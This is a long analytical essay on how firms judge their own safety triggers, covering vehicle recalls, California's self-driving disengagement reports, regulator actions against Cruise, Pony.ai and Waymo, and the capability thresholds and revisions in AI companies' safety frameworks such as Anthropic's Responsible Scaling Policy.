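The GM, Ford, Hyundai and Kia cases are well documented because investigators suspected the companies of acting too slowly. Carmakers could reasonably object that these few penalised cases reveal little about the nearly 15,000 vehicle recalls since 2005, most of which led to no such penalty.

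Checking only suspicious recalls can't establish how often recalls in general are late. Suppose manufacturers carry out 900 recalls in a year, and NHTSA checks the timing of the ten that look most suspicious and finds eight late and two on time. The other 890 have not been shown to be either late or on time, so the true share of late recalls could be anywhere from about 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 80 percent rate among the suspicious recalls shouldn't be applied to all 900, because suspicious recalls are probably late more often than average.

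A random sample of recalls, with access to each firm's files, would narrow this range considerably. Ford's consent order comes closest to this, since it requires the company to review every recall from the previous three years, including those nobody had questioned, and to file new recalls if necessary. But Ford has to check only whether each recall covered the right vehicles, not whether it was prompt.

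Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, the year after the order, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (2025). The previous record for any manufacturer was GM's 77 in 2014, the year of the ignition switch scandal. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025's recalled vehicles, report finds* (2026) puts Ford's share of all vehicles recalled in 2025 at 45 percent.

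Ford and GM each set their record while under unusually close scrutiny. They may have been missing triggers and found them once they looked harder, or they may have begun recalling vehicles over problems they would once have judged too minor. Ford may also have had more faults to find, since it had struggled with high warranty and recall costs for years. NHTSA's annual totals don't show how many of Ford's recalls came from the review, or how many of the recalls NHTSA influenced that year were Ford's.

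Even so, new defects alone are unlikely to explain either record, since GM's came in the year of its scandal and Ford's in the year after its consent order. At least part of the increase probably came from a change in how the companies judged the evidence. If so, the number of recalls a manufacturer issues in an ordinary year depends partly on how much outside scrutiny it expects.

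## Deciding what counts as a failure of a self-driving car

When a self-driving car gets into difficulty during a test, the person behind the wheel has a second or two to take over. The company decides afterwards whether to report the episode as a failure. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to make this judgement and send a yearly summary to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

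Like a drug maker's report of a side effect, a disengagement report was easy to send and did not require the company to stop anything. But the DMV published each company's figures, and outsiders read them as a score, so companies had some reason to keep their counts low.

### Two readings of "safe operation"

The California Code of Regulations counted a takeover as a disengagement only when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" immediate manual control. Under that wording, a company didn't have to report a takeover at the end of a driver's shift.

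What counts as a failure depends largely on how the word "requires" is interpreted. Suppose two companies each test identical cars on the same streets for 100,000 miles, and each company's drivers take control 500 times. In 300 cases they do so for routine reasons, such as a lunch break. In 180 the driver feels uneasy and takes control as a precaution, although the car would have handled the situation. In the other 20 the car would have hit something or broken a traffic law.

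The first company counts every takeover that a trained driver reasonably believes is needed for safe operation. It reports 200 disengagements, or one every 500 miles. The second replays each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. It reports only the 20 that would have ended badly, or one every 5,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better, although the cars drive identically and both companies can defend their reading of the rule.

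The simulator may also miss failures. If its pedestrians behave the way the car's software expects, the replay will show no failure in exactly those cases where the software was wrong about real pedestrians. The first company, by contrast, can improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous.

Published disengagement rates have differed between companies by far more than a factor of ten. For 2025, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog gives averages of 60,000 miles per disengagement for the self-driving car developer Zoox, nearly 20,000 for its competitor Waymo and 646 for another, Nuro. Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles the year before. Its cars may have got worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or begun to count more events, and the averages alone can't show which. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit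 Holders in California* (2026) describes the disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Researchers have used the filings anyway. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* cites earlier work, including a 2018 article by Favarò, Eurich and Nader on the trends and triggers of disengagements and the limits of the regulation. Pooling the filings doesn't remove the differences in how companies count. The two companies in the example together average one disengagement every 909 miles. If the first company stops testing, the average rises to 5,000 miles, even though no car drives any better. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* reports that nine companies that filed reports for 2023–24 had stopped testing and withdrawn from the programme.

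### Driving that the reports left out

According to the same release, every company met the filing deadline of 1 January 2025, compared with 90 percent for drug makers. A yearly summary is much easier to send on time than thousands of individual reports. The DMV can see at once if a summary is missing, but it has no similar way to notice an event that a company left out.

The test mileage covered by the reports grew unevenly. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) gives about 500,000 miles for one yearly cycle and over 2 million for the next. The total later passed 9 million, then fell to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*. From December 2024 to November 2025, the latest period, companies again logged more than 9 million miles.

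The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, up from 552,895 the year before. For driverless cars, the rule counted deactivations required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Nobody was behind the wheel to notice when one was needed, so the company had to rely on the car's software, remote staff or complaints from other people on the road.

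Companies no longer had to report disengagements once they moved from testing to commercial service under a deployment permit, just as they began to carry the public in large numbers. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo, which runs the state's largest robotaxi service, covered 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025 and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. A 2024 bill would have extended the reporting duty to deployed cars from July 2025 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*), but the DMV still described them as exempt in February 2026.

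A company could also develop automated driving without reporting any autonomous miles. The rule covered only systems at Level 3 or above on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives in some conditions, and the person must be ready to take over when asked. Miles driven in simulation, on private roads or in other states didn't count either.

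Tesla is the best-known example. According to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, it reported no autonomous miles while "shadow-testing" its software. In shadow testing, a person drives while the software runs in the background, so engineers can compare what it would have done with what the person did. Tesla had no autonomous miles to report under the state's definition, but outsiders learned nothing from its filing about how well the software drove.

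The boundary between driver assistance and autonomous driving still matters now that Tesla sells rides. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains that Tesla's California service operates under the kind of permit a limousine company uses, which doesn't require the safety reporting that applies to Waymo. In March 2026 a state official said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in California. That is correct if Tesla's drivers supervise the cars throughout. But a company that describes its product as driver assistance avoids having to decide which events to report.

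Rules that California adopted in April 2026 make it harder for a company to settle whether its vehicle is autonomous just by how it describes the vehicle. The DMV may base that decision on the manufacturer's own demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media.

### Why California replaced the reports

California's regulator concluded that companies' disengagement reports contained too much, although firms that judge themselves might be expected to report too little. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that commenters wanted to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and that the department agreed. The industry collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely connected with safety.

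Companies had an interest in saying this, since they wanted a lighter reporting duty. But the DMV could check the claim against years of filings, and firms had a plausible reason to over-report. Omitting a required event could put a company's permit at risk, while including an event that wasn't required only made its average look worse, so a cautious lawyer would advise reporting doubtful cases.

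The department's final statement of reasons also shows how unclear the duty had been. In it, the department described the old rule as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. Companies would have filed very different reports depending on whether they followed the text or the department's description. In the earlier example, a company that followed the description would have reported all 500 takeovers, or one every 200 miles.

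Over-reporting can hide a danger even when no one intends it to. If a company reports all 500 takeovers, only 4 percent of the reports describe serious ones. An official who reads 25 reports at random will find one serious case on average, and has a 36 percent chance of finding none.

### What the new reports measure

The rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 replace the single count of disengagements with several narrower reports, some of which leave the company much less to decide. During testing, for example, a company must report hard braking on any road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A computer can apply this definition to the car's records, so two companies with identical cars on identical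 routes should report the same number.

Hard braking isn't always a failure, since a car ought to brake hard if a child runs into the road. But unnecessary braking can cause a crash that no one could explain from a count of takeovers. Research cited by the California State Assembly found that 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023 NHTSA investigated complaints that cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, braked too hard and caused such collisions. It closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

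Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Before this requirement, the DMV had learned of such stops only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority had counted them from emergency calls, but it warned in January 2023 that the calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops, because most stops happened late at night when few people were around.

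This definition leaves out some serious disruption. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and Waymo left one call on hold for 53 minutes. But the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't meet the new definition, since nobody had to retrieve it.

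The closest replacement for a disengagement is a system failure relevant to the driving task, meaning a malfunction that prevents the self-driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A company testing with a driver must report each such failure that leads the driver to take over. The definition excludes lunch breaks and most precautionary takeovers, but the company must still decide what "reliably" means and whether the driver was responding to a failure.

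The new rule may also exclude some of the most dangerous takeovers. Suppose every sensor and computer in a test car works normally, but the car misjudges a junction and begins to turn into the path of a bus, so the driver takes over. Under the old rule, this was clearly a disengagement because safe operation required it. Under the new rule, a company could argue that it was not, because the system made a poor decision but did not malfunction.

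The gap is wider for driverless robotaxis in commercial service. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the regular reports their operators must send, which cover collisions, immobilisations and miles travelled. A robotaxi could drive at speed through a construction site without the incident appearing in any of these reports, provided that it hit nothing and kept moving.

Police notices for traffic violations, which officers have been able to issue since July 2026, can fill part of this gap. The manufacturer must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. But officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it may depend on the company to report complaints against itself. The rules set no specific penalty for receiving a notice.

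Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV did not appear to have published any by early December, so it is too early to say whether companies now classify events more consistently.

### Cruise and Pony.ai lose their permits

Disengagement reports affected permit decisions only indirectly. But after a serious crash, what a company told the DMV could determine whether its cars stayed on the road. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. By June 2026, it had acted against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly.

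The first was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV quickly suspended its permit. NHTSA found that the car had crashed within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down. A harmless rounding error could cause a diagnostic check to wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position, and this switched the system off. The software had in effect tripped a stop condition on a false alarm, and the sudden shutdown caused the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code at once and recalled three vehicles. The DMV later let it test again with a safety driver.

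Cruise's troubles began in August 2023, days after a state agency allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock. Its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV, a separate state agency, could have suspended Cruise's permit but instead worked with the company on a "voluntary" 50% cut to its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet.

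Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV said that the video ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging later from another agency, but Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were dangerous and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in every other city.

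Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, which Cruise released in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably interrupted it, and nobody described the part that officials might have missed. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive the regulators.

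Cruise later agreed to pay small penalties totaling about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. In that agreement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with an account that blames most of the harm on a bad connection, because a written report doesn't depend on one.

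Losing the permits mattered far more than the fines. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and GM eventually stopped funding the robotaxis.

Investigators found that knowledge of GM's faulty ignition switch had been scattered among committees for years. At Cruise, lawyers and executives knew within a day, but the company then failed at disclosure. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests why a threat to the permit may not have helped. If an honest account is likely to bring the same severe sanction as a discovered omission, a company gains little from being honest. When a regulator's only formal sanction is to stop all of a company's driverless cars, each admission risks that sanction.

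### When Waymo stopped itself

The 2026 rules let the DMV impose smaller sanctions. It can now cut a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, bar it from driving on certain roads or in certain weather, or require a person in the car. Waymo soon faced one of these restrictions, but it had already restricted itself twice that year.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account. On 11 April, a Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures.

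On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the causes.

A higher body, the Safety Board, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo had therefore restricted its cars 20 days before it formally decided to recall them, which shows that a company can stop before it finishes its determination. At GM, by contrast, cars stayed in use while committees debated whether they had a defect.

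It is unclear how far Waymo acted alone. In eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company describes the restriction as voluntary and says it notified state and federal regulators. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) mentions "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents without saying who imposed them. But Waymo adopted the restriction the day after the incidents, which left regulators little time to press for it, and the earlier restriction in April also suggests that the company acted on its own.

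Waymo also had little to lose by stopping, compared with most of the firms discussed so far. Its service could continue on ordinary streets, though passengers faced longer journeys. It owned all 3,871 affected vehicles, so it could restrict them without asking thousands of owners to visit a dealer. The other factor in the decision model, the chance of discovery, was high because road workers and other drivers could see the cars among the cones.

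### When the state stopped Waymo

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

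| Date | What happened | Who stopped the cars | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | A Pony.ai car hit a divider and a sign | DMV | Testing under the suspended permit |
| August 2023 | Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one hit a fire engine | Cruise, by agreement with the DMV | Half of Cruise's fleet |
| October 2023 | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV disputed what Cruise had disclosed | DMV in California, then Cruise elsewhere | Driverless service |
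| April 2026 | Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo | Freeway driving, in part or whole |
| May 2026 | Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo | Freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Three Waymo cars entered a closure and another tried to pass police | DMV in California, then Waymo elsewhere | Driverless freeway service |

Only the two Waymo restrictions in the spring look unprompted. Cruise's fleet cut in August 2023 resembles a drug withdrawal that a company agrees to at the FDA's request, because the DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit if it had refused. Six publicised episodes can't show how often firms stop, and a company may restrict its cars for a day or two without outsiders hearing of it.

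The six cases suggest that a narrower sanction is easier for a regulator to use. The DMV took formal action against two companies in the years when it could only suspend or revoke permits, and it imposed the freeway ban within seven months of gaining its new powers. The ban let it act without ending a service that provided over a million passenger trips a month. The comparison is rough because there were far more driverless cars on the road by 2026.

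The November incidents also cast doubt on Waymo's decision about when to resume freeway driving. Waymo had stopped promptly in May, but it judged for itself that its new software was good enough to return. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV regarded the November closure as part of a pattern that earlier corrections hadn't fixed. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

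Both could be partly right. There were thirteen incursions in April and May, and three cars in a single closure in November. That difference could reflect a large improvement if Waymo drove as many freeway miles in the later period, or no improvement if it drove far fewer or if construction crews closed fewer lanes. To settle this, somebody would need to know how often the cars passed construction zones safely, and Waymo holds those records.

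In California, the DMV rather than Waymo now decides when the company's driverless cars can return to freeways. Waymo must first show the department that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In the meantime, Waymo continues to test there with trained staff behind the wheel.

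## What AI companies have promised to do at their thresholds

The DMV could bar Waymo from California's freeways because the state had written the rules and issued the permits. An AI company that makes an if-then commitment writes the rule and also judges its own compliance. It chooses which capability triggers the commitment, what it must do when a model reaches that capability, and whether competitors' behaviour excuses it from doing so. It can also change any of these later.

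### From a proposal to company policy

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to develop such commitments and persuade companies to adopt them. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards sooner, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and create agreement about which capabilities were dangerous. A long voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. METR's proposal let a company continue past its own limits if others were racing ahead, provided it had lobbied hard for regulation and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

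Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Each capability threshold called for a stricter set of safeguards, which the company named an AI Safety Level, or ASL (Anthropic, 2026). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, since the models that would need them were several generations away. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

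### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without step-by-step human direction.

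An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. Management therefore has two chances to reach the convenient answer, by finding either that the model has not reached the level or that the safeguards are good enough. A carmaker that finds a safety defect has to stop selling new cars that have it, whereas an AI company that finds a dangerous capability can keep it and continue if it also finds that its safeguards contain the danger.

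Under its competitor clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, a model reaches one of the thresholds if it can raise the rate of AI progress well above that of 2020–2024, for example by doubling it. Internal councils review the company's response, and a model that has reached a threshold can go on general release only after one of them finds the argument for its safety adequate. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

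### Two ways to meet Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and, as of 2 December, was still the newest version Anthropic listed. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic worries that automated research could advance so fast that other dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would quickly follow.

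A company's models can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five of what people cost. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically. This requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, and that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

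Doubled progress squares a year's gain rather than doubling it, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, while computing power still triples each year. For an 81-fold overall gain in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If researchers only doubled the speed of their work on algorithms, the overall gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half normal years of overall progress. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

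The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress at its old speed, even if progress would have slowed to a third of that speed without AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, and it wants to catch the point where AI improves AI in an accelerating cycle. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

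Because the condition uses the word "expect", Anthropic can trip it before the acceleration arrives. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did so in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models. A forecast can give earlier warning than a measurement, but it is harder to check. A company that would rather not meet the threshold can forecast slower progress, and nobody could show at the time that the forecast was wrong.

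Both routes also depend on what Anthropic "determines", as the five-day deadline for vehicle recalls depends on what the carmaker determines. NHTSA can at least argue that the carmaker should have known sooner. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Approval from the board and the trust is required only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already impose. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

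### When the threshold requires a stop

Anthropic's own plan for this threshold doesn't include stopping. The company promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It had finished some of this work before it reached the threshold. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the security projects, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal for breaking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early.

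Anthropic takes on one new duty at the threshold. If it redacts its public account of the risks so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

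Neither of Anthropic's promises applies if three companies are within a few months of each other, one has weak safeguards and another keeps its safeguards secret. This seems at least as likely as the situations Anthropic describes. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

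Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required strict safeguards by default, and competitors' conduct could excuse the company from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how these exceptions changed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026 the default has been a lower level of safeguards, which competitors' conduct can raise. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because it is now free to continue in cases where the old clause would have kept the stricter duty in force.

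### Rewriting the rule

A firm that doesn't want to trip a stop condition can decide that the trigger hasn't occurred, or put off deciding. An AI company can also change the trigger. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. GM's committees could argue for years about whether a stalling engine was a safety defect, but they couldn't amend the law that required GM to report one. International Harvester had to ask NHTSA for more time to report defects, and the limit is still five days. Firms in other industries can lobby for changes, as self-driving car companies did against disengagement reports, but a public agency has to propose the change and give its reasons.

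Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026. The research threshold changed in five of those revisions.

| Version | Change to the research threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development | New trigger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it into two: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI that dramatically accelerates progress | One lower and one higher trigger |
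| 3.0, February 2026 | Kept one trigger: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Lower trigger removed |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that AI capabilities must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough | Narrower |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | Narrower |

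Each of the three changes in 2026 ruled out some way of meeting the threshold. The first, in version 3.0, came two weeks after Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross the lower trigger, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Even with the later changes, Anthropic found in November that it had met the threshold, but by then meeting it no longer obliged the company to stop.

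Other revisions are harder to classify. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security measures need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the potential damage required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But it also added a requirement that the model be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need, which probably makes the threshold harder to meet.

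OpenAI also changed its framework in 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangers covered, saying the risk did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI later disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might be Critical. Soon after, in August 2026, it was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

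Companies do have good reasons to revise their thresholds. They wrote the first ones before anyone had seen the models they were meant to catch, and some were surely in the wrong place. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as a reason for stronger safeguards because it had concluded that this level wasn't dangerous enough. But a correction and an evasion can look identical from outside. Drug makers face a similar problem with failed batches, so the FDA wants them to set the number of retests before they see a result. A change to a threshold is likewise easier to trust when no model is close to it.

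### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also changed what the company had promised to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause alone if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that language but kept the safeguards already in place. It also separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended to the whole industry.

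Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models had appeared before longer studies were finished.

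Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He has said that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought this could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

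Karnofsky's case against the old promise starts with what it would have required. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar.

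Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would make anyone safer. Some competitors would see it as an opportunity. It would also be a poor warning, because a company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk in question was high. A company that paused at that point would face all the disadvantages of pausing and, he expects, would appear to be raising a false alarm.

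Finally, Karnofsky argues that the penalty corrupted the assessment, because staff who must either find a model below the line or halt the company can't easily describe the risk as they see it. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports, which describe the risk whatever its level, and a list of safety goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. He compares aiming for achievable goals to running, where he is faster when he tries to beat his own record than the world record. He rejected keeping the old promise until the last moment because it was already distorting the company's work and abandoning it under pressure would set a worse example.

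The decision model supports part of this argument, since companies should be more likely to make an honest finding when they would lose less by stopping. In effect, version 3.0 made the threshold less like a vehicle recall and more like a side-effect report, which drug makers usually send on time. But those reports protect patients because the FDA can act on them. If an AI company reports that its model is dangerous and carries on, the report protects people only if someone else is able and willing to respond.

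Karnofsky's account of the pressure is valuable because it doesn't flatter his employer. But he was also defending a change he had sought for a year, so he had a reason to stress how badly the old policy worked. His view that the company made no unreasonable calls is weaker evidence, because he took part in the assessments and Kunda's research suggests that people who want a particular conclusion can reach it without noticing their bias.

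### What people had relied on

Critics reply that people had believed the promise. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that it failed to correct that impression, and that some people now trust its commitments less. If Anthropic's promise to stop led someone to take a job there or to think strict laws less urgent, they can't go back and make that decision again. Outsiders also have less reason to rely on the new commitments now that Anthropic has dropped an old one before it applied.

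Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas Anthropic will attract less attention if it admits a high risk in a report and defends the release. They fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also argue that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

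Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, falling behind its competitors; keep the promise and invoke the competitor clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the overall risk; or drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

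Their preference is reasonable if those were the only choices. But Karnofsky's evidence of pressure is at least as good an argument for changing who makes the assessment. The members of a drug trial's monitoring committee can recommend stopping because they don't lose sales if the trial ends. Anthropic made an unwelcome finding less consequential but left the assessment to the people who had felt the pressure.

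### How outsiders have graded the promises

Two studies have compared companies' safety promises systematically. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks did not state a capability at which the company would pause development, so many of them did not clearly contain a stop condition.

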